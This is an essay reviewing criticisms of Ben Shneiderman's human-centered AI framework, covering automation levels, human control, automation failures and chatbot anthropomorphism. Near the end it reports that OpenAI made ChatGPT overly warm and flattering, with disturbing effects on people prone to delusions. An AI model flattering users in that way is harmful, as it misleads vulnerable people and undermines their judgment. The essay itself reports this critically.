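# Criticisms of Ben Shneiderman's human-centered AI and his replies

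## What Shneiderman proposed, from the 1990s to 2022

Human-centered AI (HCAI) is a program for designing artificial intelligence that raises human performance while keeping people in control and responsible. Its best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland and the founding director of its Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory. He became known for his work on user interfaces. IEA-USP's short biography, *Ben Shneiderman*, credits him with the clickable highlighted link on web pages, precise touchscreen keyboards for phones and the tagging of photos. His views on AI grew out of that work, and he was already defending most of them in 1997.

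### The debate with Pattie Maes

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into an on-screen trash can. At two conferences in early 1997 he defended the idea against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who was building software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act for the user without waiting for a command. Excerpts from the debates appeared later that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). In a 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman recalled that the quarrel began with the question of control.

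One of the programs Shneiderman demonstrated, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as colored dots, placed by year and popularity. Users narrowed the selection with sliders, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. His group had applied the same technique to the records of 4,700 young offenders. The researchers noticed odd lines on the chart and took them for a bug, but the lines turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that, which people see almost instantly.

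Maes thought this kind of display suited trained professionals with tidy data. The web was vast, unstructured and constantly changing, and most of its users had no training. They also had more and more to keep track of, and she thought overloaded people delegate. Her lab's Kasbah system let a user tell an agent to sell a secondhand CD, asking $12 at first, accepting no less than $9, and taking up to two months. She compared using an agent to hiring a car mechanic, where the owner gives up control over the details of the repair and doesn't mind as long as the car runs afterwards.

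Shneiderman conceded "half a point" to Maes. He accepted that adaptive algorithms could help below the surface, as an engine adjusts itself while the driver presses the pedal, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far had no face or character, that an agent needs a good conventional interface beside it, and that users must be able to bypass the agent. They did not settle the question of responsibility. Shneiderman held that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to blame the computer when a programmer or an operator is at fault. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but she saw no problem of responsibility unique to agents.

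Two audience questions look prescient now. One person asked how either position would work in a cockpit or in medicine, where time is short and people make mistakes. Maes replied that she had kept to applications where errors would do little harm. Shneiderman replied that operators switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, and that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. His answer supports predictable machines and thorough training, but it doesn't address machines that must act before anyone can respond. Another person asked how much autonomous behavior direct manipulation allows. Shneiderman said he favored more automation that preserves users' sense of control and their responsibility, then admitted he was "sort of not answering your question" because he did not want to adopt its vocabulary.

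*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of commercial AI agents (systems that carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction), still treats the debate as the canonical statement of the problem. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue that better algorithms alone will not fix the faults of large language models, and they propose interfaces that blend agents with direct manipulation. Henry Lieberman had built an agent that Maes described in 1997. Maes has changed her position somewhat. She remains optimistic about agents, but in an interview with Rogers, *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, she called the engineers now building them "extremely naive" about how people and computers interact. Shneiderman has changed his position less. His *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* records that he still objected to the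 word "agent" in March 2026.

### The levels of automation

By 2020 Shneiderman had a more specific target, a ten-level scale that engineers had used for four decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, introduced the scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upward the computer acts first: it always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it "decides" to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores people altogether.

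Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls this list "mind-limiting". Each step up the scale takes some control away from the person, so the scale has no place for a design that increases both automation and human control. He argues that such designs are common. A thermostat runs the heating without supervision, and its owner controls the temperature better than someone feeding a stove. He complains that the Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its six levels for self-driving cars, and he admits to having repeated it in his own writing. He told TechTalks, in an interview carried by The Next Web (2022), that the idea of levels keeps alive "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game".

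Shneiderman's reading of the scale's purpose is less well supported. He takes full autonomy to be its underlying goal, but the 1978 report was about human operators supervising semiautonomous machines, and listing possible arrangements does not necessarily mean recommending the last one. Sheridan, whom Shneiderman quotes, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. His criticism is stronger against people who later used the scale as a roadmap. There Shneiderman could cite the US Defense Science Board, which in 2012 judged the levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for development.

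### Two dimensions instead of one

His replacement is a chart with human control on the vertical axis and computer automation on the horizontal. Shneiderman wants designers to aim, "often, but not always", for the upper-right quadrant, where both are high.

That quadrant suits complex, poorly understood tasks in varying circumstances. His everyday example is the phone camera, which sets aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands while the user frames the picture, chooses the moment and can tap the screen to move the focus. Elevators are another example. Passengers choose a floor and watch their progress on a display, algorithms coordinate the cars and doors, and firefighters can override the automatic controls.

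In the lower right, automation is high and human control is low. Shneiderman accepts full computer control here for airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons, because they must act faster than a person could. Since the consequences of failure are serious and nobody can step in, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once the product is in wide use. In the 2021 essay, however, he wrote that no weapon should be fully autonomous, though he granted that the case for autonomy in defensive systems can be strong.

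The upper left holds activities people want to do themselves, such as riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking or playing with children. A computer might help with training or review, but the pleasure comes from mastery, so Shneiderman leaves full control to the human. The lower left, with little human control or automation, holds simple devices like clocks and mousetraps, as well as land mines.

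One of the paper's examples, pain medication for a patient recovering from surgery, covers all four quadrants. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control. A more automated machine could vary the dose by time of day and body-sensor readings, but the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. A hand trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total to prevent an overdose. The design Shneiderman favors keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose, and explains to the patient why limits apply. It also connects the device to a hospital control center, where staff monitor hundreds of these devices and handle failures.

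The control center shows that the "human" in human control need not be the user. The same applies to cars. Shneiderman rates the self-driving cars of 2020 as highly automated but with inadequate human control, and hopes that cars will have plenty of both by 2040. He also expects drivers to do less over time, while regional centers modeled on air traffic control supervise thousands of vehicles. A passenger in such a car might control very little, yet the system would still score high on his vertical axis. The paper gives no unit for either axis and leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research.

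### Too much automation, and too much control

Shneiderman marks danger zones at two edges of the chart. At the top, excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes, so his human-centered AI includes interlocks, which can override people to block unsafe actions. For example, an ignition lock can require a breath test before the car starts, and an oven can keep its door shut above 600 degrees Fahrenheit.

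Excessive automation lies at the far right, and the standard example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software meant to prevent stalls relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Angelique Taylor recounts in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the sensor gave faulty readings and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. According to Shneiderman's 2020 paper, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and the pilots had no training in switching it off. His 2022 book opens with the crashes, and his 2022 essay *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* cites them again as proof that excessive automation can kill.

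The case supports his point that pilots cannot override a system they don't know about. It is a less clear test of his whole framework, because a single point of failure, a manual that didn't mention the system and missing training all contributed to the crashes. A second sensor might have prevented them without giving the pilots any more control. Shneiderman acknowledges the sensor problem but emphasizes the designers' overconfidence. He groups the crashes with other failures that he blames on too much autonomy, including a Patriot missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War.

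### The 2022 book: metaphors and governance

*Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, early 2022) expands the framework into an argument about how engineers imagine their machines. Shneiderman separates two goals of AI research. The science goal is to match or exceed human abilities, often by imitating them, and the innovation goal is to build useful products. He considers both legitimate but thinks designers make a mistake when they carry the habit of imitation into products. He uses four pairs of metaphors to express the difference and prefers one metaphor in each pair. The examples below come mostly from his keynote slides, *Human Centered AI*.

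| He argues against | He prefers | Examples of what he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agents | Supertools | Spelling correction, route choice in navigation apps, the Bloomberg terminal for financial data |
| Teammates | Tele-bots | NASA's Mars rovers, the da Vinci surgical system |
| Assured autonomy | Control centers | Hospital monitoring rooms, traffic management centers |
| Social robots | Active appliances | Dishwashers, thermostats, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, pacemakers |

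A supertool is a powerful AI system that its makers design and describe as a tool. A tele-bot lets a person work in places that are hard to reach by hand. Advocates of assured autonomy want guarantees that a machine will behave well by itself, whereas a control center gives people detailed displays for watching and directing it. The last pair reflects Shneiderman's long-standing objection to anthropomorphism, which means treating machines as human-like or designing them to seem so. He accepts that social robots may have some value as entertainment, and perhaps as company for older people.

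The preferred column includes systems with considerable autonomy. A Roomba steers around furniture on its own, a pacemaker sends pulses without any action by the patient, and the rovers avoid obstacles unaided while controllers on Earth choose the destinations. Shneiderman's distinction therefore rests on who sets the goal, who can step in later and who answers for the result, not on whether a machine ever acts alone.

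Design alone will not secure any of that, in his view, so the book adds four layers of governance. An article of 2020 with the subtitle *Three Fresh Ideas*, also by Shneiderman, had proposed three. Killoran and Park (2024), in *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, set out the four:

- Software engineering teams test for errors and bias, and build in audit trails, records of a system's actions that let people find out afterwards what went wrong. The model is the flight data recorder.
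- Companies maintain a safety culture, in which leaders commit money and staff to safety and employees report failures and near misses.
- Independent bodies such as auditors, insurers and professional societies review and certify products from outside.
- Government agencies regulate. In the 2021 essay Shneiderman found a national safety board for algorithms appealing, but thought it more realistic to strengthen the agencies that already exist.

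Shneiderman expected resistance. The table of contents he posted for *Human-Centered AI* lists a "skeptic's corner" in each of the five parts. He uses these sections to present counterarguments to the preceding chapters, according to HFES's *Book Review* (2022).

Critics have repeatedly raised four objections to Shneiderman's ideas since the 2020 paper. Some say the framework is too vague to tell a designer how much human control is enough. Others argue that human control fails when a system is too fast or too capable for people to supervise. Critics also say he neglects misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend. Defenders of human-like design think he overstates the harm it does, and this dispute intensified after he began to campaign against chatbots that say "I".

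## 2020 to 2022: is the framework clear, and does it work for fast systems?

Most reviewers of the 2022 book liked its aims but questioned how designers could use it, starting with the chart. Neither axis has a unit, so designers have to place a product by judgment, and writers who adopted the chart have placed things differently.

### Reading the chart

Spell-checking is a good test of the framework because Shneiderman uses the example himself. In 2020 he named it as a kind of automation that preserves the user's control, and his slides list spelling correction among the supertools. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, calls the framework revolutionary but rates a word processor with a spell-checker as low automation and low control, where Shneiderman puts mousetraps and land mines. The low automation rating is defensible, since a spell-checker does little of the work of writing,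 but the low control rating is much harder to defend because the writer can ignore every suggestion.

In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) change the label on Shneiderman's horizontal axis from "computer automation" to "AI autonomy", which means something different. A washing machine automates most of the laundry but doesn't choose what to wash or when. Liu and Xu also think the framework marks high autonomy with low control as a problem, but Shneiderman puts airbags and pacemakers there and approves of both. He is partly to blame for the confusion, because in his 2020 paper he often writes "automation/autonomy", as if the two were the same, and associates the lower-right quadrant with computer autonomy.

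Shneiderman's treatment of his own examples also changes. In 2020 he placed the automatic transmission in the lower right of his framework, among predictable tasks that need little human control. By April 2022 he was pointing out that drivers can still take control of it on steep hills and icy roads. The sympathetic review from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) interprets the goal as automating as much as possible while keeping the fullest human supervision. That would be a clear rule, but it isn't quite Shneiderman's, because he would not automate piano playing and would automate airbags completely.

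A chart can prompt ideas without measuring anything, and the 2020 paper also contains more concrete advice. Under its "Prometheus Principles," designers should keep the relevant objects and actions visible, let people work in quick, small, reversible steps, acknowledge each action, show progress and confirm completion. A team could check a product against that list. The principles cover how to give people control, but they don't resolve the complaint that nobody knows how much control is enough.

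Elsewhere, the book offers a scale for rating how trustworthy a system is. Killoran and Park commend the attempt but doubt the scale would be useful, because it relies on subjective items such as "fairness was tested". They fear it could become a superficial way to justify a design without proper testing. They think trustworthiness, dignity and justice have no common measure, and would rather give developers incentives to test systems before release and to build in meaningful human control.

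They object to scoring values, which leaves room for the narrower, task-specific measures of control that Shneiderman called for in 2020. One could, for example, measure how long operators take to override a machine and how often they succeed. His 2022 essay on control includes no such measures.

### Whose control, and whose skill?

A review of the book in The New Atlantis objects that "human control" can mean control by someone other than the user. The reviewer's best example is Shneiderman's plan for regional centers that supervise cars. The book also suggests letting authorized police, fire and ambulance crews take control of nearby cars, much as they use special keys for elevators. The reviewer grants that this is human-centered, but it puts regional operators and the emergency services ahead of the driver, whom one would expect to come first.

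This criticism seems right and substantive. Shneiderman can reply that people already accept such overrides in elevators, but overriding a vehicle could keep someone from reaching a protest or a lawyer's office. The chart has only one entry, but it would need a separate one for each person with a claim to control.

The same reviewer dislikes the book's jargon and its faith in procedure. Shneiderman proposes that each development team appoint a "bias testing leader", and the reviewer asks who will watch the watchers. This criticism is a little unfair, because the book adds outside auditors and government regulators for this reason, and the review mentions both. The reviewer also asks what "fairness" means, which is harder to answer with more oversight.

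In 2023 the philosopher Gloria Andrada raised a different problem, with Shneiderman's promise to amplify human abilities. Andrada argues in the review *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that doing more with a machine can mean handing an ability over to it. One example is satellite navigation, which gets people to more places, though growing evidence suggests it can weaken their own sense of direction. Andrada agrees that interfaces with good controls help, but wants designers to study what each technology does to its users' minds. Andrada also doubts that every culture ranks self-efficacy and autonomy as highly as Shneiderman does.

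The navigation example is awkward for Shneiderman because he uses it too. In his 2022 essay, he presents it as a good way to share control: the driver picks the destination, the algorithm offers routes and the driver chooses among them. But a driver can have full control over the route today and still be unable to find the way without the device next year. The framework describes a single moment of use, so it doesn't account for this loss of skill.

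Shneiderman does not appear to have replied in print to Andrada or to The New Atlantis. But he had already conceded part of Andrada's point in the 2020 paper, which lists among its "difficult questions" how people lose skills they may need when automation fails and how they struggle to stay alert when they seldom have to act.

### Machines that leave no time

Ron Baecker, another longtime researcher in human-computer interaction, praised Shneiderman's book in a March 2022 review but worried about speed. He separated uses of AI by the consequences of an error. If Siri mishears a request, the user can repeat it more slowly. He considered self-driving cars, care for older people and autonomous weapons harder cases, because there will be too little time for human control, or people will think there is too little.

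The two possibilities need different answers. An airbag has to inflate before anyone can react, however it is designed. In the care of older people, time may often be short because there are too few staff. Shneiderman's demand for human control is compelling there, because an employer could hire someone to watch.

Liu and Xu describe a general dilemma for developers of fast systems. Developers can slow a system down until people can follow it, which loses much of its value, or run it at full speed, which leaves supervisors unable to monitor it in real time. Liu and Xu give the example of a trading algorithm that destabilizes a market before any trader can respond.

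Shneiderman had already discussed that example. In the 2020 paper, he notes that high-frequency trading programs have caused losses of billions of dollars within minutes, but adds that market managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage. In medical care or legal advice, there may be time to question a recommendation or ask a colleague. Life-critical systems, however, often require rapid action, and the consequences may be irreversible. So his answer for fast systems is that human control may come afterwards if someone can undo the harm. This is a better answer than his critics give him credit for, but it doesn't cover the irreversible harms that worry Baecker most, such as a missile strike.

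For those cases the book, like the 2020 paper, asks for "great care and constant review of performance", a passage that The Next Web's *Why we need human-centered AI* (2022) quotes. Constant review is sound practice and has made aviation safer. However, it lets people improve the next version of the machine without giving them control over what the current one is doing.

The same article reports Shneiderman's answer to two other arguments for reducing human control: that people make many mistakes, and that few users will bother to learn the controls. He thinks better interfaces can deal with both problems, and he points to elevators, cameras and medical devices that people operate successfully. These examples show that ordinary users can manage well-designed controls, but they aren't relevant to speed, because an interface can't give a person more time to react than the event allows.

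### What happens when automation fails

Most automated systems do leave people time to step in, if someone is paying attention and still knows what to do. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long doubted both conditions. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends this argument to AI agents. Shneiderman cites Bainbridge as a critic of autonomy, but her argument also counts against the designs he prefers if "high human control" means supervising a machine that almost never needs help.

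The standard numbers come from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that predate today's AI, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and other members of the team defended what they call the lumberjack effect. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

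| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steepest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, automation's correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is startling, but the studies were few and small, so it is probably less precise than it looks.

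These experiments are limited evidence against Shneiderman's case. Most of the participants were students, and none of the experiments trained them to expect a first failure. Shneiderman has held since 1997 that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, so the experiments left out one of his main remedies. Another remedy is a display that makes the machine's state obvious. The meta-analysis found no clear benefit from better displays but had too little data to rule one out, and in slides from a 2021 talk, posted by NASA, Wickens says that transparency can reduce the problems that follow a failure. The experiments also rank systems by automation alone, so they show that high automation carries a risk, but not that a design with both high automation and high human control must share it.

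Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, ran a more realistic test, with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. A computerized system helped the crews run test procedures at several degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling faults, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

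Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the computerized helper, whereas in the experiment a valve in the plant failed and the helper kept working. They also objected that there were only eight crews in each condition, that the study had no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings fitted the predicted trade-off. The first objection is the strongest. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that more automated help need not hurt experts as long as the help works. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled the question for real workplaces.

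Like Shneiderman, Jamieson and Skraaning distrust levels of automation as a guide to design. In a reply to another researcher, they argue that complex systems are essentially unpredictable, so designers cannot simply deduce how people will perform from general data. That argument applies as much to Shneiderman's two-axis chart as to a list of ten levels.

Recent driving studies have mostly had similar results to the older experiments. Downes (2025) reports in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* that psychologists at Macquarie University found that people using automated driving systems recognized hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated both their awareness and their readiness to respond. But *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier results as mixed,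 with some studies finding that partial automation leaves drivers with a poor level of mental workload and others finding about the same workload as in manual driving. The Macquarie result is more troubling for human control, because a driver who feels ready has no reason to pay closer attention.

### Four types of control

Shneiderman's fullest reply on how much control people need, and when, is the April 2022 essay. It does not answer any critic by name. Shneiderman proposes four types of control:

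- **Degree of control** is his substitute for levels of automation. Cruise control, for example, helps drivers manage their speed.
- **Shared control** divides the features between person and machine, as in his camera example.
- **Time frames of control** let a machine act from moment to moment while people make the slower decisions.
- **Evolution of control** recognizes that the right division changes as a technology matures. Early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and it took decades of refinement before most drivers accepted them.

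Time frames are the most useful of the four against the objection from speed. In Shneiderman's example of an aircraft, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, while the pilots fly the plane from minute to minute. Ground controllers and airline managers decide on speed, altitude and flight plan changes over hours. The managers also schedule maintenance from week to week, using recorded data on each aircraft's engines and on all aircraft of the same design. Nobody could intervene in a millisecond adjustment, but it would be odd to call the flight out of human control.

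This works because the millisecond decisions are narrow, engineers understand engines well, and the slower layers can correct most of what goes wrong in the fast one. If either the fast decisions are less narrow and well understood or the slower layers can't correct them, the layers help much less. The 737 MAX had pilots, controllers and maintenance managers, all working in their proper time frames, but its software still brought down two aircraft before any of them could work out what it was doing.

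Driverless taxis are a more encouraging case. According to Liu and Xu, Waymo's cars drive themselves and ask a remote center for help with problems such as road closures. If help doesn't arrive in time, the car parks somewhere safe. By 2023 the cars were making about one request every 3,300 miles. A driver who had to act that rarely would soon be out of practice, but the staff of a center that serves many cars may handle such requests all day. This argument for Shneiderman's control centers works only when the car can safely wait, but his critics have not really answered it.

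### Driving, one task at a time

The essay also replaces the question of how autonomous a car should be with a list of tasks. Shneiderman gives five example tasks and says there are dozens.

| Task | How the essay divides it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or changing the route | Mostly the driver, with automation showing the options |
| Responding to emergency vehicles | The driver, who may have to follow hand signals or spoken commands |
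| Parking | Can be highly automated |
| Controlling speed | The driver chooses the speed and cruise control can hold it |
| Following a lane | Fully automated in some circumstances |

This table is much clearer than the chart. An engineer can dispute it line by line, and could add a time frame and a responsible person to each row, which would answer much of the complaint from The New Atlantis.

It also casts doubt on the claim that made the framework famous, Shneiderman's view that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, although neither he nor his reviewers seem to have drawn this conclusion. He is right about the car as a whole, which can park itself and hold its speed while the driver stays in charge of the journey. But within a single task, more automation often does mean less control. The driver isn't steering while the car parks itself, and in the emergency-vehicle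 row the driver keeps control because the task isn't automated. Speed control offers both automation and control only because it combines two smaller tasks: the driver chooses the speed, and the car holds it. Much of the upper-right quadrant seems to consist of products that combine many small tasks, each done mostly by either the person or the machine.

Some automation avoids the trade-off entirely. A navigation display gives the driver more routes to choose from and takes no choice away, and the 2020 paper mentions surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. In these cases the machine supplies information or precision, and a person still selects the action. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the drawbacks of automation rose at roughly the point where the machine began selecting the action. The framework is therefore most convincing for machines that inform a person's decisions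 or help carry them out precisely. When the machine makes the decision, the framework mostly moves the trade-off to a smaller task, where designers can at least see and debate it.

Shneiderman comes close to admitting this near the end of the essay, when he asks whether cars should refuse to go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. The rule would save many lives, but it would also keep a parent from driving faster to get an injured child to the hospital. More automation here means less control for the driver. He leaves the choice to readers, asking whether they would "buy a car that limited" them.

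## 2023 to 2026: does human-like design do the harm he says?

Shneiderman had advised designers since at least 1993 against having computers call themselves "I", but chatbots brought the argument to a much wider public. In 2023 he noticed ChatGPT declining a request with "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He wanted this replaced with a statement that OpenAI had designed GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, "so that it does not respond to requests like this one".

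Shneiderman thinks human-like design misleads users about what a chatbot is and how far to trust it, and blurs who is responsible for what the chatbot does. He also thinks designers who imitate people build worse products.

The reworded refusal is mainly about responsibility, and it both drops "I" and names the company. A chatbot could also reply, "OpenAI trained me not to answer that", which keeps the first person and is just as clear about who made the decision. Most of the gain in accountability therefore seems to come from naming OpenAI.

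To support his claim about products, Shneiderman tells a story from the 1970s, when he advised a bank that was developing cash machines. Customers were nervous about getting money from a machine, so some banks gave theirs a human character. The most famous was Tillie the All-Time Teller, whose blond portrait appeared on many machines. Tillie didn't last long. "They don't survive," Shneiderman said of such characters in Kashmir Hill's *Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use ‘I’?* (2025), an article in The New York Times. The comparison with chatbots is limited, because Tillie's portrait didn't help anyone withdraw money, whereas people operate a chatbot through conversation.

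### The exchange with Michael Muller

Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, argued for human-like interfaces in *On AI Anthropomorphism*, a 2023 written exchange with Shneiderman. Shneiderman opened with the reworded refusal. Muller accepted that large language models are "stochastic parrots", a common phrase for programs that produce fluent text without understanding it. But he thought they still had a convincing social presence, and that social presence comes in degrees, as it does with animals. He supported strict regulation of AI that pretends to be human to fool people, and considered that separate from exploring new technology.

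Shneiderman replied that he objects when designers talk about machines as if they were human, because it leads to poor products, but he doesn't mind when the owner of a boat or a Roomba does so. His example was Elon Musk's insistence that Teslas use only video because human drivers use only their eyes, which Shneiderman called a deadly mistake. He also cited the historian Lewis Mumford, who saw the imitation of people and animals as an obstacle that inventors have to overcome. Shneiderman argued that when designers assume computers should converse as people do, they overlook what screens do better, such as showing a lot of information at once.

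Muller answered with the example of the Programmer's Assistant, an experimental coding helper with a personified interface. He said none of its users were confused about what it was, and that they thought of it as an extremely helpful "smart toaster". He admitted that two earlier personified products, Microsoft's Clippy and Bob, had failed. The Programmer's Assistant shows that a personified design can work for programmers, but they know far more about software than most chatbot users.

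Shneiderman then objected to calling machines intelligent at all. He reserves words like "think", "know" and "understand" for people, as he has through six editions of his textbook. Muller offered a comparison with sheepdogs and hunting dogs, which people send out to do things and which coordinate their actions with ours, sometimes at a distance. The comparison is limited because dogs have goals of their own and something like a mind, and Muller did not think that language models have either. Unlike a sheepdog's, a chatbot's social presence suggests a mind that Muller says isn't there.

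Shneiderman accepted that one could call intelligence a continuum, but said that responsibility is "more binary", because the people and organizations that design AI tools are legally responsible for what the tools do. This is his best reply in the exchange, since the degrees of social presence Muller describes don't make a machine even slightly liable. But it doesn't show that a chatbot's use of "I" makes anyone forget who is responsible.

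They also discussed why people had rejected earlier chatbots. Muller suspected the reason was poor service, not the pronoun. The success of Alexa and Siri, which say "I", is then given as a further example "in your favor". This must be Shneiderman conceding a point to Muller, since the assistants' success counts against his own view. Apparently it is also Shneiderman who says that most users don't notice whether an interface uses "I" or "you", though some strongly dislike the deception of "I" and some feel empowered by "you". If he is right, changing the pronoun will protect most users only if it affects them without their noticing, and it would take an experiment to find out whether it does.

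### Askell and Turkle in The New York Times

Hill's article of December 19, 2025 contrasted Shneiderman's views with those of the companies that build chatbots. ChatGPT had told Hill's eight-year-old daughter that it liked dogs and would probably choose pizza as its favorite food. Shneiderman said such answers were entertaining, "but it's a deceit". He called the desire to make machines that seem human a "zombie idea" that won't die.

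Amanda Askell, who helps shape the character of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, defended human-like design in the same article, though not in reply to Shneiderman by name. She said that "I" is just how anything that speaks refers to itself, and that models have a better idea of what it is to be a human than a tool because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people. Her main argument, about safety, was that tools have no judgment or ethics, so a tool-like model might fail to push back on a bad idea or a dangerous request.

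Askell's objection is serious, but she treats judgment and personality as inseparable. Shneiderman's reworded reply is still a refusal. The breath-test ignition locks he approves of also stop people from doing harm, and nobody thinks of them as characters. Askell's objection is stronger for requests that no designer foresaw, because a chatbot needs something like judgment to recognize them. Even then, it could decline in impersonal language. Shneiderman does not appear to have answered Askell in print.

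Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, shares Shneiderman's alarm, but she told Hill that the problem is companies designing chatbots to perform empathy, not chatbots using "I". She said this design leaves some people deeply involved with a machine. If Turkle is right, a rule about pronouns would not prevent most of the harm, because a chatbot could write "That sounds so painful. You deserved better" without using "I".

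The experiments of 2025 and 2026 are easier to understand if flattery, warmth and first-person speech are kept separate. Flattery means telling users that they are right, warmth is a friendly and caring tone, and first-person speech is only a matter of grammar. A chatbot can have any one of them without the others, so flattery could do harm even if saying "I" does not. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counts first-person pronouns separately from other human-like behaviors because the pronouns are so frequent that they could obscure behaviors that matter more.

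### Does it mislead users?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, summarizes the most direct test of the pronoun "I", in which Michelle Cohn and colleagues used it to replace "the system" in a chatbot's text. The change did not make people see the chatbot as more human-like overall. It slightly affected how accurate or risky they thought the information was, sometimes in opposite directions in different contexts. The review still advises designers to avoid language that implies a human identity, felt emotions or personal opinions, especially where mistakes are costly. This advice is close to Shneiderman's but does not include his general ban on "I".

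In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues tested many more features. They recruited 2,400 people in six countries to chat with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about everyday subjects like food. One set of features made the chatbot's presentation more human-like, with a name, a human emoji, informal language and varying response speeds. The other covered social behavior, such as empathy and follow-up questions. Each participant's chatbot had both sets, one or neither.

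The most human-like version scored about 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the most machine-like one. People also wrote more to it, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and the amounts were practically identical for the two versions. Human-like features raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with a human-like presentation but a factual manner lowered it. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so these differences are suggestive at best.

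A smaller experiment may explain why trust didn't change. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 58 people, mostly young adults, talk to versions of a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, trust was 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the human-like features did not change how competent people thought the chatbot was.

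The evidence is against a simple version of Shneiderman's claim, in which people automatically trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. But users may still be mistaken about what they are talking to. In an earlier part of the same research, 75% of 1,100 people in ten countries rated an ordinary chatbot as conscious or somewhat conscious, although the researchers had told them it was a chatbot. Users can know they are dealing with a machine, as Muller says, and still make this kind of mistake. The survey question may have prompted many of these ratings, though, since fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness when describing in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. The human-like features also had no significant effect on ratings of consciousness.

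An experiment using short chats about food can find no average effect on trust and still miss serious harm to a few people, which is what worries critics most. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, told Hill that he had received unnerving messages from ChatGPT users who were convinced that their version was conscious. Hill also found that OpenAI had made the chatbot overly warm and flattering, with disturbing effects on people prone to delusions.

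### Who gets the blame?

An intuitive argument supports the claim about responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility looks more ambiguous when people say a system "decided" something than when they say a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

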